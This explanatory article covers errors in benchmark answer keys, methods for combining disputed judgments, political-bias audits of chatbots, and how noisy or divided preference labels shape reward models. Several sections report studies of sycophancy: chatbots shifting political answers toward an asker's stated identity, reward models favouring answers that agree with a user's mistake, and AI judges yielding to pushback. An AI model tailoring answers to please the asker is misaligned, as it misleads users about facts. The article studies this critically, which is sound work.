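The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* determines how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor *c* is roughly the chance that a very weak model matches the key by guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model matches it.

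Stronger models should match the key more often if it is right, with a ceiling close to 1, and less often if it is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel therefore fitted one curve with a ceiling of 1 and another with a ceiling of 0, and checked which fit the answers better. The table shows both curves for a two-option question, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5.

| Ability θ | Chance of matching the key, ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
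|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 56% | 44% |
| 0 (average) | 75% | 25% |
| 2 (strong) | 94% | 6% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two do not. With a ceiling of 1, the probability of this pattern is 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.06, or 0.8 percent. With a ceiling of 0, it is 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.94, or 31 percent. The pattern is about 37 times as probable with a ceiling of 0, so the key is probably wrong. The actual test adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each ceiling and compares the average logarithms of the probabilities.

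Land and Bikel applied the test to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. Strong models share many errors, so the real precision may be lower. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5 percent. Most of the information therefore comes from the best models' disagreement with the key, and the formula improves the ranking somewhat.

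Many of the errors came from older datasets. Mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappeared in newer benchmarks, sometimes in many automatically generated variants. If a model does well on both the old and the new benchmark, the second result partly repeats the first. Other errors came from automatic rules for building benchmarks, and some flagged questions never had a single best answer.

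In the same test, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on a leaderboard for reward models, agreed with 78 percent of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38 percent for its peers. The benchmark questions may have leaked into its 40 million training examples, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel's data cannot distinguish these explanations, but in both cases the model gains points by matching wrong labels.

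Truong and colleagues also used only the record of which questions models answered correctly. They reasoned that if a total score is a good summary of ability, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do better on the others. Their method flags questions for which this correlation is weak or negative, and human experts then review them. On nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the flagged questions were flawed. The method can wrongly flag a good question that tests a different skill from the rest, and on GSM8K none of its variants found all the invalid questions.

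In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead had an AI agent read each question with its key and grading instructions. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, flagged major problems in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety. The tool also counts unclear instructions, missing software and tests that reject valid solutions, so these figures are not rates of wrong keys.

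The researchers compared the tool's findings with lists of known problems in three benchmarks. The tool found between 63 and 83 percent of the listed problems, but only 41 to 58 percent of its findings matched the lists. Some of the unmatched findings were real problems that the lists had missed, so the tool's true precision is probably higher.

| | Land and Bikel | Truong and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
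|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Models' right and wrong answers | Models' right and wrong answers | Questions, keys and grading files |
| Benchmarks | 7 | 9 | 168 |
| Share of findings confirmed | 95% of the top 200 | Up to 84% | 41–58% |
| Confirmed by | AI models | Human experts | Lists of known problems |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the three teams checked their results differently. The two statistical methods require little extra work once enough models have been evaluated on a benchmark. An agent can examine a new benchmark before any model has been evaluated on it, and can also suggest a correction.

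### Errors that models learn too

All of these tools depend on models disagreeing with the answer key where it is wrong. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents, shows how this can fail. It contains 400,000 pages from tobacco company archives, divided into 16 types such as letters, memos and resumes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed the whole collection and found that about 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5 percent for resumes to 31.3 percent for letters.

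A model that never matched a wrong label could score at most 89.5 percent on such a benchmark, but the best published score is 98.8 percent. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, the model with that score must have matched at least 89 percent of the wrong labels (9.3/10.5). It would be almost impossible to predict random mistakes this well, so the errors were probably systematic, and the model could learn them from the training pages, which came from the same collection. It may also have memorized some, since about 35 percent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages.

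A tool that flags labels when strong models predict something else would miss most of these errors, because the best model predicts the same wrong labels. In Land and Bikel's test, stronger models would match the wrong label more often, so the question would appear sound. A model never trained on RVL-CDIP's labels might do better, but only if it had not learned the same mistakes elsewhere.

Some of the 10.5 percent may also reflect different category definitions. RVL-CDIP's makers never published criteria for their 16 categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. After they corrected the labels and the benchmark's other defects and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

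Disputed facts can create the same problem. If the author of an answer key and the strongest models have all learned the same false account of a historical event, the models' answers will match the key and no statistical test will flag the error. If someone then corrects the key, the strongest models' answers will no longer match it, and a test may flag the correct answer as a mistake.

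## How can answers be scored when people disagree about the truth?

Someone who finds an error in an answer key can correct it. But when raters disagree about the right answer, a benchmark's makers have to turn conflicting judgments into a label, and their method can determine which answer is marked correct.

### Four ways to combine judgments

A majority vote records the most common answer and treats all raters as equally reliable. Expert adjudication sends disputed items to someone more knowledgeable, as the physics auditors did when they had a third reviewer settle disagreements. Reliability weighting gives more weight to raters who are right more often. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer.

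The methods can give different results for the same votes, for example, when one rater who is right 90 percent of the time calls a claim true and two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time call it false.

| Method | Recorded label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | False |
| Adjudication by the first rater | True |
| Reliability weighting | True, with 80% probability |
| Soft label | 33% true, 67% false |

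The 80 percent figure is based on the assumptions that the raters err independently and that the claim was equally likely to be true or false before they voted. If the claim is true, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that the claim is true is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent. The stronger rater's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 9, and each weaker rater's vote multiplies them by only 1.5, so it would take six weaker raters to outvote the stronger one.

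### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Usually nobody knows in advance how reliable each rater is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated this for patient records, where the true answer was also unknown. Their method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for AI raters. The first step uses the current estimates of reliability to calculate how probable each answer is for every item. The second uses those probabilities to update each rater's estimated error rates. A program can start from the majority votes and repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing.

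The method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can recognize a rater who misses many true claims but rarely accepts a false one. In a simulation with such uneven errors, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered 88.1 percent of the labels from three raters per item, while a majority vote recovered 79.4 percent. The advantage shrank to about 3 percentage points when the errors were even and no rater was adversarial.

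According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model assumes that, for any given true answer, raters err independently. Without an answer key, it can score raters only by how well they agree with one another, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels".

Suppose five raters judge a long list of true-or-false claims. Three copy from one source that is right 60 percent of the time, and the other two work independently and are each right 90 percent of the time. The copiers always give the same answer, so they win every majority vote. An independent rater agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 58 percent of the claims (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

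| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three copying raters | 60% | 100% |
| Two careful raters | 90% | 58% |

The next round gives the copiers more weight, so the estimates never recover, and adding more claims does not help. The developer could instead include some claims whose answers are known from an independent source and measure everyone's accuracy on those. Even then, the developer would have to count the copiers as one vote, because eleven copiers treated as independent raters would outweigh the two careful ones (1.5¹¹ is more than 9²).

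AI judges come uncomfortably close to this example. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the answer key. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into a number of independent votes:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

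On the main dataset, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Many sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But even where at least 80 percent of the humans agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

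When AI judges are more accurate, their errors can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. On politically disputed questions, however, people may disagree about which examples to trust.

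### Keeping the disagreement

Soft labels record how annotators' answers were split instead of marking one answer as correct. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators read an ambiguous sentence one way and 40 read it the other way. If a benchmark scores models against this split using the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, a model does best by giving the more popular reading a probability of 60 percent. A model that gives it 90 percent does worse, although it would be marked correct against a majority label.

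Estimating a soft label reliably requires many raters. Chance typically shifts a 60 percent share by about 22 percentage points with five raters per item, and by about 5 points with 100. The label also depends on which raters are chosen. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another find a comment offensive, a panel split evenly between the groups gives a soft label of 50 percent, but a panel with nine times as many raters from the first group gives 74 percent.

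A soft label gives the share of people who chose an answer, which is easy to misread as the probability that the answer is true. For an ambiguous sentence or an offensive comment, the benchmark is meant to measure people's reactions. But a soft label from ordinary adults would be a poor answer key for a factual question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

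Bridging methods look for answers that people with opposing views accept. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the corrections are. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, introduced the Community Notes algorithm. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the algorithm replaced a majority rule and that Meta is introducing a similar system.

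Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain the model behind it. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

Here μ is a general average, and *iᵤ* is higher for users who rate generously. The numbers *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the user and the note on a line that the program learns from past ratings and that mostly corresponds to political left and right. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side. The term *iₙ* measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their side, and X bases publication mainly on this term.

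Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1. Users on the left give one note an average of 0.9 and users on the right give it 0.1, while both sides give a second note 0.7. If 80 percent of the raters are on the left, the first note has the higher simple average (0.74). The bridging model attributes most of that note's support to politics and estimates its underlying helpfulness at only 0.5. The second note therefore ranks higher, and one side can't get a note published just by having more raters.

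The method has trouble when one side is wrong. If most people on one side believe a false claim and reject an accurate correction, the correction's ratings look like those of a partisan note. Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed 2.3 million notes and found large differences between topics.

| Topic of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
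| Elections | 7.4% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.9% |

Notes on divisive topics may also be worse, so these figures alone do not show that the rule suppresses good corrections. More direct evidence comes from a Center for Countering Digital Hate report cited in *Community Notes* (2025), in which 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to be published.

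People are divided by more than politics. When Andreou and Sirivianos let the model place people on two lines, the second appeared to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream media. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided people on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may deserve their low ratings. A rule requiring agreement on both lines would be even stricter, and vaccine notes would need support from people who distrust the agencies the notes cite.

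X also sometimes stops displaying a note after publishing it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined such notes and found that ratings from people with different views had lowered the notes' estimated helpfulness. A benchmark could use published notes as evidence that a correction has broad support, but it should treat unpublished notes as missing data. It would also need another check for mistakes that both sides share, because those easily pass the bridging test.

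### The Washington Post audit and its replication

Researchers who measure political slant in chatbots face the same choice of labels. In 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified each answer as giving left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

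The Post had told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level. An independent replication with two models started with these conditions, then removed them step by step.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
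| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Few users ask for a 30-word answer, and one that short has little room for a second side, so the first two changes make the test more realistic. One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged the models to argue for one side.

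The last change is more debatable because it alters the set of questions. The replication kept only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed a question about conquering new territory for resources, which few people in either party would consider an ordinary policy dispute. But because the rule is based on partisan opinion rather than evidence, it would also keep a question with a well-established answer if enough partisans rejected that answer.

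Claude's score of zero also doesn't rule out a slant, because an answer counted as giving both sides even if it clearly preferred one. Under stricter scoring of the remaining questions, 29.5 percent of Claude's answers and 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's showed some preference for the left. The judges were newer models from the same two companies, so they may share some of the slant they were meant to detect. The replication shows that the Post's numbers depended heavily on its instructions, but it still found a leftward lean in both models.

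### When the answer depends on who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models adjust to the person asking. They gave six models questions from the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew surveys. For the main comparison, they used the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans and measured which party's answers each model's were closer to. They sometimes added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

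| Stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models leaned left by default and right when a conservative asked. On a finer measure of distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models may have had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the models were already answering as if the asker leaned left. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, close to the 87 percent for a progressive asker. They usually guessed that the unidentified asker was a researcher, pollster or academic.

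A model could read the added sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Their supporting evidence includes a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model leaned by default and how far it moved right. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from six models and the default score is part of both quantities. If every model ended up in the same place when a conservative asked, those that started further left would have moved further.

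The experiment still shows that testing a model with one default prompt cannot establish how it will answer different users. An audit should vary the asker's identity and report the range of answers. For factual questions, that range also measures accuracy, because whether vaccines cause autism does not depend on who asks.

### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers have mostly moved away from asking a model for its opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as arguing for a Democratic health policy and arguing for a Republican one. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally with both, including by offering similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. The conditions were unequal because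 Claude had standing instructions from Anthropic to be even-handed and GPT-5 did not.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores single answers to about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics, each from five political perspectives. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models, and that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias. The second figure includes answers on all topics, such as recipes and code, so if one answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased.

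In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured Helpfulness Consistency and Sentiment Consistency separately. Helpfulness Consistency is high if the model gives useful answers to requests from both sides. Sentiment Consistency is high if it uses similar rhetoric for paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while one that writes propaganda for anybody can do the reverse.

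They also ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on newer models, so four models now have scores on three measures.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Post) | Even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5 looks like the most biased of the four models in the Post's audit, but the second-least biased on the other two measures. These results are compatible because a model can give a left-leaning answer when asked what the government should do and still write equally good speeches for both parties. Calling a model "politically neutral" therefore means little without specifying the measure.

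Phan and colleagues then used their criteria as a training reward. In Political Consistency Training, a judge compares the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and rates it from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A rating of 3 receives the highest reward, and the program multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score so that evasive answers receive little. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the Sentiment Consistency of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. On Anthropic's test, the model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent, higher than that of any leading model they tried.

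### Where the evidence is one-sided

Balance is a reasonable goal for questions about values, but for factual questions it can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for the case that vaccines cause autism and the case that they do not. Honest answers would be lopsided, because large studies from several countries support only the second case. The chatbot could make the two cases look equally strong only by exaggerating the first or weakening the second, so an even-handedness score would reward it for misleading the user.

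Consistency training has a similar problem, since its reward contains no term for factual accuracy. Suppose the true cost of a policy is $2 billion, and one party says $2 billion while the other says $10 billion. An answer at the midpoint would be $6 billion. If the second party raised its claim to $20 billion, the midpoint would rise to $11 billion, so a party could move the target by exaggerating more. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the gap between left and right framings and leaves consensus positions alone, but they caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

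Combining accuracy and balance in a single score hides the conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90 percent of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half of all answers failed without one. A reader who saw only the 90 percent figure could easily conclude that chatbots get nine in ten election questions wrong.

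### Who decides that a question is settled?

A benchmark could first label each question as settled or open, then score settled questions for accuracy and open ones for balance. Anthropic and OpenAI already assume this distinction. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But graders cannot determine from either phrase which questions are open.

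Many political questions need more than one label. "Should schools require measles vaccination?" raises factual questions about safety and effectiveness, and a question about how much a government may demand of parents. A benchmark could require accurate statements on the factual questions and a fair account of the main positions on what government may demand. This would settle some disputes about slant, because a chatbot could reject a false claim about vaccines without taking a position on mandates.

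Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence settles the factual parts. Developers have a conflict of interest, because they could improve a model's score by calling difficult questions open. Government agencies can change their position for political reasons, as the CDC did. A bridging method would tend to classify a question as open whenever one side rejected the answer, so any large enough group could block an answer that the evidence supports.

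Specialists are better placed to judge, but they can share mistakes, and the people who choose the panel can influence its verdict. Each published label should therefore include the evidence behind it, the date and any dissent. The benchmark's makers should not change a label only because one party rejects it.

But they can show how much the disputed labels matter. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and people disagree about whether 20 of them are settled. Two models each earn 72 points on the other 80. On the disputed 20, model A always states what the specialists consider established, and model B always presents both sides as equally plausible.

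| Label for the 20 disputed questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 92 | 72 |
| Open | 72 | 92 |

Publishing only one of these rows would make one model look 20 points better. With both rows, readers could see that the models differ only on those 20 questions and examine the evidence for each question.

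## What do reward models learn from wrong or disputed judgments?

Developers also train chatbots on people's conflicting judgments. A benchmark's makers can publish two scores when people dispute a label, but a reward model gives each answer a single number. Training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high numbers, so raters' mistakes and disagreements can change what the chatbot says.

### From choices to rewards

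Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The reward gap that fits an observed preference *P* is *d* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). If 90 percent of raters prefer A, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

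Now suppose inattention flips 20 percent of the labels at random. Of every 100 labels, 90 should favor A, and 72 of those still do. Two of the ten that should favor B now favor A. The observed preference for A is therefore 74 percent, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. In general, flipping a share *f* of the labels changes a true preference *p* to 0.5 + (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − 0.5).

| Labels flipped at random | Observed preference for A | Reward gap |
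|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With enough data, A keeps the higher reward until the flips reach 50 percent, at which point the labels contain no information.

A smaller reward gap weakens the effect of the chatbot's later training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training ideally makes the probability of each answer proportional to its old probability times *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward. The developer sets how strongly training favors high rewards by choosing β. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot ends up giving A 90 percent of the time with clean labels and 74 percent with the flipped ones. Raising β to 2.1 would bring A back to 90 percent.

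### Errors on one subject

Errors that favor the same wrong answer can do more damage than random errors, even when far fewer labels are affected. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 2,000 are about vaccines. Careful raters would prefer the accurate answer 90 percent of the time on every subject, but a common misconception flips 80 percent of the vaccine labels. Only 26 percent of those labels now favor the accurate answer, and the reward gap is −1.05, so the false answer earns the higher reward even though only 1.6 percent of all labels were flipped. Randomly flipping 20 percent of all labels would have changed 20,000 of them without ranking the false answer above the accurate one on any subject.

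Raising β to 2.1 would increase how often the chatbot gives the false answer from 74 to 90 percent. An overall accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because vaccines make up only 2 percent of the comparisons. If the test labels came from the same raters, accuracy might not fall, since the reward model would match the raters' mistakes. Similarly, one reward model in Land and Bikel's test matched many wrong benchmark labels.

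Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found that publicly available reward models sometimes score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, sometimes as a tentative guess and sometimes as a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of candidates, agreement with the user rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

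Raters may lead a reward model to score a wrong answer higher by choosing answers that sound supportive, or by sharing the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Their experiment cannot confirm either cause, because it measured finished reward models, not raters. A reward model could also have scored the wrong answer higher because it hadn't learned the right one.

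### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Raters do not always have firm preferences to record. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers on 20 trials each. On four of the trials, Wu then showed workers the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked why they had chosen it. The workers missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. The substituted answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

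Annotation platforms record the original choice without swapping it, so the 91 percent figure is not an error rate for ordinary labels. In about a third of the swapped trials, the workers' reasons fitted their original choice better than the substituted answer, so some may have remembered what they chose and not objected. But the workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent, so many of their choices were probably close to arbitrary.

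AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but insisted that the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. Nine of the 15 models almost always noticed, however, when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them.

Wu tested how much bad labels matter by randomly swapping some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and training reward models on the altered data. The average reward gap fell by half when 16.3 percent of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6 percent were swapped for one with 2 billion. For the 90 percent preference in the earlier example, the formula predicts that the gap halves when about 19 percent of the labels are swapped.

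Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20 percent and 4.5 with 30 percent. Accuracy depends only on which of the two rewards is higher, and random swaps mostly shrink the gap between them. Even so, the model trained with 30 percent of labels swapped ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

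Corrupting close calls did far more harm. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, both models lost nearly all of the signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are presumably most likely to err on close calls, so their mistakes may do more damage than the same number of random ones.

Wu also had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to select the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. When half of the training labels had been swapped, the selected answers scored no better than randomly chosen ones, as expected from labels that carry no information. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its selections rose as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 numbers is usually greater than the highest of eight, even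 when the numbers are meaningless, so a developer cannot take a rising reward as proof of better answers. This model had learned, among other things, to score long answers higher.

Both reward models were smaller than those companies typically use, which Wu puts at 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. The larger of the two tolerated about twice as much corruption as the smaller, so the thresholds may well be higher in commercial systems.

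It is unclear whether real datasets contain this much noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool based on confident learning to look for wrong labels in five datasets. It flagged 3.6 percent of the labels in HelpSteer, 39 percent in HH-RLHF and 48 percent in SHP. Many of the flagged labels may be correct. The paper lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the dataset's number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool examined each answer separately. A poor answer can deserve the label "chosen" if the alternative was worse, but the label will look wrong when the answer is examined alone.

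### One reward for a divided population

Raters may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. The most common cause was the length of the answers. Unclear prompts and differences of taste were also frequent, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 percent of the conflicts. Reward models trained on these data favored one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

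A reward model's input usually includes the question and the answer but nothing about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. They proved that when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

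For example, a chatbot might answer a question about vaccines and autism by saying that there is no link (A), that the question is open (B) or that vaccines cause autism (C). Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 percent distrust the research and rank them B, C, A. B gets 40 percent of the votes against A and 100 percent against C, so its Borda count is the average, 70 percent. A gets 60 percent against each alternative, so its count is 60 percent. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward, although B is wrong and most raters prefer A.

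| Training data | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| All votes, without answer C | 60% | 40% | – | A |
| Majority label for each pair | 2 wins | 1 win | 0 wins | A |

Answer C decides the result even though every rater thinks B is better than C. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here it changes the winner from B to A, which improves accuracy only because the majority is right.

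Borda counts favor answers that few people strongly reject. That can be useful when people want different things from a chatbot, but on a factual question it can reward vague answers. The raters could also manipulate the outcome. If the 60 percent who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

The set of candidate answers also affects the result. If it included three paraphrases of A, and raters had no preference among the four versions, each version would score 54 percent and B would fall to 52 percent. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method is sensitive to such near-copies and proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This sensitivity could matter in practice because chatbots write most of the candidates and often repeat themselves in different words.

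Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else, it is worth 1.2 points on average. But 80 percent of users prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

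No training method can fully solve this problem with comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with two raters, two answers and unlimited data, a method's estimate of the average reward can be arbitrarily far off. The standard method ranks answers by their average value when hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer. Disputes over politics or vaccines are unlikely to meet that condition, because people disagree much more about some answers than about others.

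### Reward models that predict disagreement

When raters split 60 to 40, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the answers about equally good or two camps hold strong opposite views. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

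*P* = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some labels mark the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Judging answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 20.3 percent. A version that predicted probabilities for a set of possible scores reduced it to 13.4 percent, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

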